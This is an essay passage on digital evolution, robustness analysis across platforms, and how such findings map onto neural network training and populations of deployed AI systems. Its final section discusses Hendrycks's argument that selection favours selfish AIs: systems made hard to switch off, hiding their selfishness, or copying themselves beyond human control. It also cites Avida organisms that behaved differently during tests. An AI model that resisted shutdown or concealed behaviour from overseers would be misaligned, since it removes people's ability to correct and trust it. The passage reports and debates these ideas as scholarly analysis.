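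| Instructions with no numbers embedded in them | Steady adaptation | Redcode and Z80 machine code |
| Ceiling on the population | Loss of diversity when resources are abundant | Living populations that grow when food is plentiful |
| One parent for each offspring, by default | Takeovers by a single complete genome | Species that exchange genes |

The middle column lists suspicions, most of them untested. Still, if one of these features could plausibly produce a finding, seeing that finding in both Tierra and Avida is only weak evidence that it is general.

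### Does agreement confirm anything?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, attacked the idea that agreement between models is evidence. If we know one of several models is true and all of them imply a result, the result must be true. But if we know they are all false, their agreement doesn't make the result true, and if we don't know whether any of them is true, the result remains unproven. Tierra and Avida are certainly false in many respects as models of living things. For example, both use a scheduler to run their organisms, which has no counterpart in bacteria.

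Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that useful models are partly true and partly false. He wrote C for the core that the models share and V₁, V₂ and so on for the parts that differ. If C implies the result when combined with each admissible V, then C alone implies it. If the alternatives tested cover only part of the range, confidence that C alone implies the result grows with how much they cover. The core itself still needs evidence. Observation enters when the modeller chooses the core and again when someone tests its predictions, so Levins was not proposing a way to find the truth without observation.

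This reply works well against the claim that false models can teach us nothing. For digital evolution, the core would be that programs inherit variations and compete for limited resources, as living things do. But the reply requires the platforms to differ in their other assumptions. If every platform compared gives processor time to whatever copies itself fastest, that rule is in effect part of the core, whether or not anyone intended it. Their agreement is then evidence only that inheritance, variation and competition produce the result under that rule.

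In *Buyer beware*, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) object mainly to shared assumptions. Modellers in biology and economics often replace one false assumption with another and keep many more unchanged, so their models are rarely independent. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robustness analysis is a method of discovery, not confirmation. On their view, the reason to believe the claim about poisons would be that someone had intervened in a real predator-prey system and seen the predicted effect, and agreement between models would then add nothing.

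Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend the practice. If a modeller replaces an unrealistic assumption and the result stays the same, the result did not depend on that assumption, and learning this is progress. However, *Derivational Robustness and Independence* notes that the defence needs the old and new assumptions to be independent, because otherwise both could introduce similar errors.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Getting the same result after replacing one assumption shows that the result doesn't depend on that assumption, but not whether it depends on the others. The history of survival of the flattest fits Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's account quite well: experiments in Avida suggested the effect in 2001, and Sanjuán and colleagues tested it in a virus in 2007. But the Avida experiments had also shown that the effect depended on the mutation rate, so the virologists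 knew what to vary.

### Ruling out rival explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach thinks that both sides have focused too much on independence. His main example is Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, which the botanist Robert Brown saw in pollen from one plant in 1827. Pollen from other plants moved too, so the unusual shape of the first grains was not the cause. Powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, also moved, so the cause was not a vital force in living matter. These experiments were far from independent, since they shared most of their equipment and could have shared many errors. They were still good evidence, because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

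In Schupbach's account, a new test counts if we would expect the result under the favoured explanation and expect its absence under a surviving rival. Two nearly identical models can therefore be more informative than two very different ones, as long as they differ in a way that tests the rival. A result that fails such a test is also informative. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure called the mesosome, which biologists dismissed as an artifact when they found that its presence depended on how they had prepared the sample.

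One example from digital evolution is the finding that genomes shrink when mutation rates rise. The favoured explanation is that long working genomes suffer too many harmful mutations.

1. Perhaps the short genomes arose by chance, or those populations differed in some other way. In Avida, Gupta and colleagues swapped the high and low rates halfway through, and genome lengths began to reverse.
2. Perhaps genomes shrink because short programs copy themselves faster, and frequent mutation gives selection for speed more variants to work on. In Aevol, long genomes take no longer to copy, and they still became compact at high rates.
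3. Perhaps Aevol's genomes shrink only because large rearrangements delete so much at once. Gupta and colleagues limited changes in length to 10 per cent per generation.
4. Perhaps genomes shrink only because both platforms set the mutation rate per site. Neither experiment rules this out.

The fourth possibility limits the claim rather than competing with it. The claim should read "when the rate per site rises", and the natural next test would be to fix the rate per genome. A third platform that also used per-site rates would add little evidence.

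Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments such as Brown's but doubts that it extends to models. Molecules hitting a particle explain why the particle moves. But if several epidemic models predict that a measure will wipe out a disease, the measure's future success cannot by itself explain their predictions. The explanation would also have to include the models' reliability in predicting whether the measure will succeed, just as a person's weight explains the number on a scale only if the scale works. Harris argues that Schupbach's account therefore fails when models make incompatible assumptions about the system they represent.

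In digital evolution, the strength of this objection depends on what the claim is about. For a claim about self-copying programs, a run is a direct observation of the subject, much as Brown's experiments were. A claim about finches or bacteria needs more than agreement between Tierra and Avida. It also needs an argument that both platforms are reliable guides to those organisms in that respect.

### As independent as bacteria are of flatworms

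Ofria and colleagues made a much bolder claim at the end of their 2002 comparison of instruction sets. They conceded that their artificial chemistries might look ad hoc, but believed that some of the results were universal. They wrote that Avida's results seemed "at least as independent" of its underlying physics and chemistry as the results of experiments with bacteria are of the choice to use bacteria rather than flatworms.

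In support, they cited four studies of standard questions in evolutionary biology. All four used Avida, and by the calculation above, adding more studies on one platform does not reduce an error built into that platform.

The claim compares how much a result varies between platforms with how much it varies between species. Testing it would require running the same experiment on several platforms and in several species, and no published study seems to have done both for any result. The comparison also sets a lower standard than it appears to, because bacteria and flatworms share DNA, a common ancestor and almost the same genetic code. A result that holds in both could still depend on any of these, which was Ray's reason for wanting a second example of life.

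It makes more sense to test the claim one finding at a time. One of the four studies examined survival of the flattest, and the later virus experiment gives that finding better support than Ofria and colleagues had when they wrote. Their own example of a universal result, that evolvability is associated with robustness to mutation, has weaker support because it rested largely on five languages running on one platform. Robustness was strongly correlated with genome length, and a language that let genomes change length easily could also make new functions easier to evolve. Length might therefore explain the link. Other findings plainly fail the test. In Tierra, whether evolution looked gradual or punctuated changed with the instruction set, even though the platform stayed the same.

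### An instance can be unrepresentative

The philosopher Robert Pennock, a co-author of Lenski and colleagues' study of EQU, argued in 2007 that digital organisms are instances of evolution, not just simulations of it. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a self-copying program does produce copies, which inherit its errors, and some leave more descendants than others.

This is a strong argument, and it answers part of Harris's objection. If an Avida population is evolving, a single result from it is enough to show that evolution can produce that result. EQU evolved in Avida, so selection can build a feature from many interdependent parts. That conclusion doesn't require a second platform, provided the software worked correctly.

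But claims about what evolution usually does need a representative sample, and any one instance of evolution may not be typical. Avida's eight-instruction replicators could all evolve, yet only one of their two main classes evolved computational traits.

The platforms are a biased sample too. The programs in Coreworld died out, and few people went on to use it for research on evolution. Biologists mostly study digital evolution on machines that somebody chose because evolution works well on them, so the fact that programs adapt easily there is weak evidence that self-copying programs adapt easily in general.

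An experiment can also be an instance of evolution in one respect and a model in another. In Zaman and colleagues' work, the hosts and parasites really evolved in response to each other. But the rule for infection was a model of how viruses enter bacteria, and the rise in host complexity probably depended on it. Pennock's argument applies to the coevolution, but the infection rule needs the same checks as any other model.

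### Steps for a substrate-independent claim

A researcher who wants to say that a finding does not depend on the substrate could take these steps. The first two are enough for an existence claim.

1. State the claim so that it can fail elsewhere. "Genomes shorten when the mutation rate per site rises" can fail on another platform, whereas "evolution favours simplicity" is too vague to fail anywhere. The measure has to mean the same thing on each platform, which rules out raw fitness.
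2. Rule out software errors and faulty measurements on the original platform.
3. Vary the settings over a wide range, including those that seem irrelevant, and report where the result disappears.
4. Change the rules most likely to be responsible, one at a time. In LaBar and Adami's experiments, the advantage of small populations vanished once deletions outnumbered insertions.
5. List the rival explanations that remain, and for each one find a platform that lacks the feature it relies on. Write down beforehand what each explanation predicts there.
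6. Include a platform whose code and ancestor come from people who did not build the first. If the result fails there, find out which difference was responsible before calling it an artifact.
7. Work out the mechanism in a simple mathematical model, and use it to predict when the effect should stop. A slow, robust genotype should lose when mutation is rare, and in Avida and the virus it did.
8. If the claim extends to living things, test it in a living population. Choose one that differs from the platforms in whichever shared feature looks most suspicious, such as a species that exchanges genes if every digital organism had a single parent.

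## Comparing digital evolution with neural network training

Researchers could test survival of the flattest in a virus because viruses, like digital organisms, copy themselves and mutate. A neural network in training does neither, so before applying a finding from digital evolution to training, we have to decide which part of the training setup corresponds to each design variable.

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic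 gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data at each step.

| Design variable | Nearest counterpart in training | What matches | What does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Architecture (how the neurons connect) and parameterization (how the adjustable numbers set the weights) | Both limit what can be built and determine what a small change does | Instructions are separate operations that mutation can swap; the architecture usually stays fixed while the weights change gradually |
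| Mutation operator | Optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and noise in the updates | Both determine which variants come next | Mutations occur whether or not they help; the optimizer follows the loss |
| Processor time | Compute budget | Both limit how long the search can go on | Organisms compete for processor time and copy themselves with it; the experimenter gives each training run its budget |
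| Reward scheme | Loss or reward function | Both determine which changes last | Avida's rewards give an organism more descendants; a loss changes the weights directly |
| Population layout | Parallel runs | Several candidates develop at once | Parallel runs usually never meet, so none can displace another |

The last pair is the weakest match, because parallel training runs that differ only in their seed are more like replicate runs of Avida than like neighbouring cells on its grid.

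Digital evolution and neural network training are most alike in their reward schemes, especially in reinforcement learning, where a reward function scores the network's answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several answers to the same question, then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If every answer is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. With eight answers per question, a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time gets them all wrong in 92 per cent of groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to such training, therefore recommends tasks that the model already solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time. Avida had the same problem when EQU was the only rewarded operation, because no program earned a reward until one could perform it.

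### Where the mechanisms differ

Gradient descent uses the loss to choose the direction of each update, whereas mutations are random and selection acts on them only afterward. This difference matters more as the number of weights, n, grows. A small step straight down the gradient lowers the loss as much as any step of that length can. A random step of the same length typically changes the loss only 1/√n as much, and half the time the loss goes up. That is about a thousandth as much with a million weights, and about 1/32,000 as much with a billion.

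However, random mutations can together move a network in a consistent direction when selection acts on them. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved that if mutations to a network's weights are small enough, mutation and selection are equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. The noise averages out over many independent runs. Their simulations showed the same correspondence for mutations of finite size.

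This result doesn't apply to Tierra or Avida, because their programs are made of discrete instructions rather than continuous weights. The smallest possible mutation changes one instruction, which may break the whole program. Continuous weights also allow training to reward a network for being slightly less wrong, while an Avida organism is rewarded only if all 32 bits of its answer are right.

A trained network also doesn't copy itself. The training software stores and updates the weights, much as Aevol's software copies its genomes, so nothing in training corresponds to selection for an efficient copy loop or to Tierra's parasites.

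Finally, most training changes one model, so there are no competing models to displace it and no rare types for selection to favour. Evolution strategies are a partial exception. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) explains, these methods make many slightly altered copies of a network, score each one and move the weights by an average of the alterations, weighted by score. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to adjust all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, which many researchers had thought impractical. But the averaging merges the copies into one network at each step, so separate lineages never persist and specialists cannot coexist as they do in Avida.

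### Three kinds of evolved brain

One way to connect the two fields is to evolve neural networks and compare them with other systems evolved on the same task. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, did this with simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each agent had four sensors with a blind spot in the middle, so it had to watch a block for several steps and remember what it had seen.

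Hintze and colleagues used three kinds of brain. Markov Brains are networks of logic gates whose wiring can evolve. The other two, recurrent networks and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), have fixed wiring that connects nearly everything to everything else. For each kind, they evolved 400 populations of 100 agents over 10,000 generations and analysed the agents that performed perfectly.

| Brain | Runs that reached perfect performance | Smearing of information | Robustness to sensor noise |
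|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Brain | 154 of 400 | Least | Highest |
| LSTM | 64 of 400 | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Recurrent network | 130 of 400 | Most | Lowest |

Smearing measures how much information about different things overlaps in the same node. Suppose one node holds 0.2 bits about a block's direction, 0.5 about its location and 0.3 about its size. The overlap for each pair is the smaller of the two numbers, so the node's total is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A node that holds information only about size scores zero.

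Evolution was the same in all three cases, so the differences must come from the brains. These differences do not show that smearing makes a brain fragile, because the trend line joins only three averages and Markov Brains also differ from the others in using binary values and evolving their own wiring. Comparing more and less smeared brains of the same kind would be a better test. Hintze and colleagues did not train any of the networks with gradients, and had no gradient method for Markov Brains.

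### The same picture from two searches

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with the same architecture that were found by different search methods. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was the output of one small network, which received the coordinates of a point and returned its colour. Users chose the parents of the next generation from 15 pictures. The NEAT algorithm then mutated the networks, which started small and gained neurons and connections over time.

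One lineage evolved a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered form, then used SGD to train a second network of the same form, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. The two pictures looked the same, but the networks produced them differently. Each network takes a position as input, so the activity of every neuron can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and some neurons corresponded to features such as the mouth. The SGD network had no clear symmetry until its output layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open or close the skull's mouth, whereas such changes in the SGD network distorted the picture.

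Kumar and colleagues call the evolved kind of organization a unified factored representation, because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the other kind fractured and entangled, and suspect that large language models have it too. Their evidence for that is indirect. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese.

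The comparison doesn't show that evolution builds better networks than gradient descent, because SGD had a fixed target and Picbreeder's users often did not. The table separates the difference in search method from the difference in targets.

| Search | No fixed target | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution with NEAT | Regular, compact networks in Picbreeder | Networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals |
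| Gradient descent | No established method | Fractured networks |

The upper right cell comes from a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images without human users. Kumar and colleagues take the result as a hint that the open-ended search may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradients.

Two later experiments in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) support that view by getting more regular networks out of gradient descent. The first kept the evolved wiring, reset the other weights and retrained them, which partly restored the symmetry. The second pruned an ordinary trained network from 5,477 weights to 343 by removing neurons that duplicated others in the same layer. This left a more regular network, while other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did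 not. The results also depended on having the right depth, which differed from picture to picture.

Do and colleagues scored a network by the share of its weights that they could disturb while an image-recognition model still identified the object. This measure is very close to mutational robustness and has the same weakness. Weights that do nothing raise the score, just as idle code makes a genome look robust.

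Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss rather than the wiring. They trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalized the first when that activity was hard to compress. The first network's internals were then more regular when it drew a butterfly. They also tested a small language-model-style network on division modulo 97, where networks often memorize the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty, the network reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual training steps, comparing medians over eight seeds. That count covers only the main network's steps, so the saving in computation may be smaller.

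Regular internal structure seems to have practical benefits, such as less forgetting when a network is retrained. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly retrained networks on part of their input range and measured how much performance worsened on the rest. A hand-built network for the function y = |x| can hold the slope in a single weight, so learning a new slope for positive x also correctly changes the slope for negative x. Networks organized this way, including some from Picbreeder, forgot much less than ordinary ones, provided that the new training suited their organization and the change was not too large. Evolutionary methods do not guarantee this benefit, since *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) links evolution strategies to more forgetting in language models.

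These studies are not fully independent. Lehman and Stanley also co-authored the papers by Kumar and Sheppard, and Do's group used the same Picbreeder images. The division task is the best evidence that the benefit extends beyond small pictures.

### How much the training setup matters

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and too little by the kind of network they produce. In one example, a small network learned three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. The network retained the earlier versions better when trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, than with SGD or AdamW, which treat each weight separately. The Shampoo-trained network also stored its information in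 fewer dimensions, although all three networks started from the same weights.

Another of their examples multiplies each weight's update by a power of the weight's own size. If the power is 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 for the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay near zero, and the experimenter can later delete them. Rewriting the weights in a different mathematical form has the same effect, so parameterization and optimizer are not fully separate in training. Similarly, Bryson changed what random substitutions produced in Avida by padding its instruction set.

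Pascanu and colleagues compare their small examples to thought experiments, so the results provide little evidence about how large the effect is in big models. More generally, they argue that an architecture may be able to express a solution that the optimizer cannot reach. Similarly, in digital evolution, replicators can be written in SUBLEQ but never arose in SUBLEQ soups.

The seed also affects a network's internals. In a language model, attention heads determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 configurations of small language models, most of them 50 times with different seeds, and compared each head with its closest match in the other runs. In one eight-layer model, average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Using only the closest matches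 probably understated the differences. AdamW, which shrinks weights during training, made the heads considerably more consistent across runs than plain Adam.

Reinforcement learning varies more from run to run than supervised learning, in which the network learns from correct answers, according to *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes similar warnings from 2018 and 2021. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward functions, with three seeds each, on a measure of how far the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. Rewarding accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and rewarding faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by 0.06, but the three accuracy runs span 0.18, so a comparison based on one run of each could have favoured either reward.

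The usual error bar on a neural network's test score leaves out variation between training runs, because it reflects only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from sampling questions.

Some results do survive a change of seed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which language models do worse than chance on a task with repeated names. This dip appeared in all nine runs, of which three varied the seed, three the data order and three the starting weights. The runs test whether the dip is due to random variation, but they all used the same size of model, so they don't test whether it depends on architecture.

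### Evidence that networks converge

Many researchers find that different neural networks represent data in similar ways, which suggests that training depends less on design choices than the results above imply. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that networks become more alike as they improve, even when their architectures and data differ, because they all approach the same model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no agreement on what the networks converge to. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) concludes only that models trained for similar tasks sometimes converge to some degree.

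Part of the similarity may come from the way researchers measure it. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) cites a re-examination of the hypothesis, which argues that greater depth or width can raise similarity scores. Shared architecture may also contribute. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, compared with 0.612 after training. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity reflects shared architecture and data. Shared assumptions weaken the evidence from agreement between Tierra and Avida in the same way. But the two scores cannot establish the paper's conclusion. Untrained models could be alike because they have learned nothing, and training could replace that similarity with a new one by teaching them some of the same things.

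Results can converge at one level of detail and still depend on design at another. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, was much more consistent across seeds than individual attention heads. Two networks may therefore hold similar information overall but compute it with different parts. Anyone who claims that a finding holds "across networks" needs to specify the level they mean.

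### Would shorter programs win in training?

In Tierra, shorter programs win when every organism gets the same time slice, because they need fewer turns to copy themselves. In neural network training, the length of a language model's answers is a better counterpart to program length than the number of weights, which usually stays fixed throughout a run. GRPO compares the rewards of several answers to the same question and updates the weights to make the higher-reward answers more probable, which also affects later answers.

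The original version of GRPO averages the loss within each answer and then across answers, so each token (a word or part of a word) counts for less in a longer answer. A variant called DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the group. Suppose a group contains two correct answers and two wrong ones, which GRPO's standard calculation scores +1 and −1 respectively. The table shows the push on each token, in thousandths, before other adjustments.

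| Answer | Length in tokens | Averaged within each answer | Averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | +2.5 | +1 |
| Correct | 400 | +0.6 | +1 |
| Wrong | 100 | −2.5 | −1 |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.6 | −1 |

Averaging within each answer reinforces short correct answers most, but it also penalises short wrong answers most. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, as a result, models that are usually right drift towards shorter answers and models that are usually wrong drift towards longer ones. It describes the effect as modest in GRPO, where the two influences roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a related method.

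Averaging over all tokens removes this difference, but *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that it gives the longer group of answers more influence overall. If the two correct answers had 100 tokens each and the two wrong ones had 400 each, the wrong answers would have 80 per cent of the weight. So neither rule is neutral. Tierra's supposedly neutral time slices had a similar bias, since they rewarded organisms for occupying space they didn't use.

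The claim "shorter answers win" would therefore need at least these conditions:

1. The model produces both short and long answers to the same questions.
2. Short answers are correct as often as long ones. A short program in Tierra can do everything selection requires of it, but a short answer may leave out reasoning that the model needs.
3. The averaging rule gives tokens in short answers more weight, or the reward penalizes length directly.
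4. If the advantage comes from the averaging rule, correct answers have more influence on the updates than wrong ones.

To test it, an experimenter would change only the averaging rule, use several seeds and record the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. This would be like changing only the exponent in Tierra's slicer. The averaging rule might affect little besides length. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), removing GRPO's length bias left performance trends much the same.

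Even if all four conditions held, short answers would be favored for a different reason than short programs are. Short programs are favored because they finish sooner, while GRPO normally waits for every answer in the group before updating the model. A system that updated the model on whichever answers finished first would be a closer match, because short answers would be overrepresented. But it would also penalize short wrong answers more often. Tierra has no equivalent penalty, because a program that fails to copy itself leaves no offspring but does not make similar programs less likely to succeed.

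## Populations of deployed AI systems

Training usually changes one network at a time, but deployed AI systems form populations. Companies offer competing models, customers fine-tune them, and users write prompts for agents (language models that carry out tasks using instructions and tools). Results from Tierra or Avida can be relevant to such a population only if selection acts on it.

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three. They don't need to copy themselves, because a new model can inherit from an old one through reused data or imitation.

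| Condition | Developers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | Different base models, and fine-tuned versions of each | Agents with different prompts, tools or memory |
| Inheritance | Copied weights; reused architectures, data and training environments | Copied prompts; advice that one agent passes to another |
| Retention that depends on the variant | Developers build on models that perform or sell well and retire others | Users keep agents that do the job and drop the rest |

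Deployed AI systems don't always meet these conditions. A million copies of one model with the same prompt add no variation. If a company retires every model after two years regardless of performance, retirement doesn't select for any trait. Prompts probably fit the conditions best, since people can copy them almost word for word, edit them slightly and drop the ones that fail. A prompt can also stay in use after the model it was written for is retired, and may then have a different effect.

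The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for the evolution of traits, separates selection from other causes of change:

change in average = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of successors an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the change in z from an individual to its successors. Suppose half the agents in a population use 200 tokens per answer and half use 400, and users copy the brief agents three times as often, so w is 1.5 for the brief agents and 0.5 for the others. The covariance is −50, so selection alone lowers the average from 300 tokens to 250. If everyone who copies a prompt also includes new instructions that add 30 tokens per answer, the second term is +30 and the average falls only to 280.

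The equation holds in any substrate. But the sign of the covariance depends on what users reward, and Lewontin's conditions leave that open.

### Hendrycks's argument and the replies

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection will probably make the most influential AIs selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. In his example, an AI that is easy to switch off is less likely to survive than one that a company has tied so closely into its daily operations that switching it off is inconvenient.

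His argument has five main premises.

| Premise | General to selection, or dependent on a design? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI systems vary, resemble earlier ones and spread at different rates | A fact to check for each population |
| 2. Selection acts wherever these conditions hold | General |
| 3. Selection will be strong, because AIs change quickly, come in many kinds and face intense competition | Depends on the market and the pace of development |
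| 4. Selection favours selfishness, and what makes animals cooperate will not make AIs cooperate with humans | Depends on who or what controls copying |
| 5. People who select against selfishness will fail or fall behind their rivals | Depends on what they can measure and what their rivals do |

The fullest reply is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions, and in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) Boudry grants that selection works in computers as well as in living things. They first disagree with the argument at premise 3.

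Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical Darwinian evolution, small undirected changes pass from parent to offspring. AI developers borrow improvements from rivals, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and can partly foresee what a change will do. This makes AI development less like Avida, but not necessarily slower. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry treat AI that can evolve as a serious threat. Their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says such AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Steels calls the potential speed of this evolution "deeply alarming".

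On premise 4, Hendrycks argues that AIs will have reason to return favours only while humans have something to offer them, and that kin and group selection would lead AIs to help each other rather than humans. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders have made many dog breeds docile by stopping aggressive animals from reproducing, which meets Lewontin's conditions but produces the opposite of selfishness. They accuse Hendrycks of using a minimal definition of selection to show that it applies to AI, and then predicting its results as if no one were guiding it.

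This objection is right that the three conditions don't determine the direction of change, but it doesn't show that people will choose well. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that an army could breed AIs for lethality, and that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

Hendrycks had partly anticipated this reply. He argues that competition pushes developers to accept effective but selfish agents, because those who reject them may lose to those who accept them. He adds that agents might hide their selfishness. Boudry and Friederich respond that an agent with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish, so selection has not explained where the selfishness came from. They add that for deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without designers acting against it.

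Ofria's Avida organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during a test. They had no motives to hide, so concealment can evolve without prior selfishness. But Ofria noticed this behaviour and eventually put a stop to it. People who select AI systems can do the same if they measure behaviour outside the test and are free to act on what they find.

Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Stuff reports that they consider catastrophe less likely under breeder-like control. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be dangerous. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely people are to lose control of copying. Tierra and Avida can't show how likely that is, because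 their designers gave the organisms control of copying from the start.

### Cooperation with three base models

Experimenters can also apply selection directly to language-model agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of 12 agents play a giving game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, one agent in each pair decided how much to give up, and the other received twice that amount. Roles alternated and no pair met twice, so no agent could repay a gift directly.

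If nobody gives, everyone ends with 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, average wealth rises from 10 to 15 in the first round and doubles in each of the next 11 rounds, reaching 15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720 units.

Vallinder and Hughes made five runs of ten generations with each of three base models. In each generation, the richer half of the agents survived after 12 rounds. Six new agents then received the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own versions. On average, cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that the same selection procedure can have different results on different models.

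Each model had only five runs, and cooperation also failed in two of the Claude runs. If each run counts only as a success or a failure, a difference as large as three successes in five against none would arise by chance about one time in six. Another version of the game, in which agents could pay to reduce a recipient's wealth, gives stronger evidence that the models differed. Average wealth rose with Claude and fell sharply with Gemini. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, compared with 0.06 per cent for Claude agents.

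The base model is part of these agents' substrate because it determines how an agent acts on a given strategy. It is also the mutation operator, since it writes the new strategies. In the best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors, whereas in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. The trends may therefore come partly from how each model rewrites advice rather than from selection. The second term of the Price equation would capture this effect. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule it out, so their experiment suggests that results depend on the substrate but cannot show which of the model's two roles matters.

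Cooperation also depended on what agents knew about each other. By default, an agent could see the recipient's last donation, what the recipient of that donation had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. When Vallinder and Hughes cut this to one round, cooperation increased less with Claude, and the weak increase with Gemini disappeared. Recipients normally got twice what the donor gave up, and changing this multiplier to 1.5 or 3 left the overall pattern the same.

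The starting strategies may also have mattered. First-generation agents gave an average of 44 and 47 per cent in the two failed Claude runs, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that runs fail when initial giving is below some threshold. However, even if initial giving had no effect, the two failed runs would have the two lowest averages one time in ten.

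### Two markets for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added a control without selection. Each population had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with different prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each output token cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the model replaced it by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The neutral runs had no money, and each round replaced two randomly chosen agents with variants of other randomly chosen agents. The agents never learned the rules or their own results. Pilgrim and colleagues made ten runs of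 each kind.

| Condition | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out more of their working were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 between tokens and accuracy across 1,751 agents. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral runs, so selection did not create it. Selection for short answers therefore removed the working that the model needed. For example, one evolved prompt begins, "You are a silent calculator".

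The neutral runs were a necessary control because accuracy rose by 29 percentage points even without selection, about half the rise in the accuracy market. The neutral rise was not statistically significant, but the model may tend to produce more careful prompts whenever it rewrites them. The accuracy market still ended with significantly higher accuracy than the neutral runs. The evidence for selection is stronger in the token market, which moved in the opposite direction from the neutral runs.

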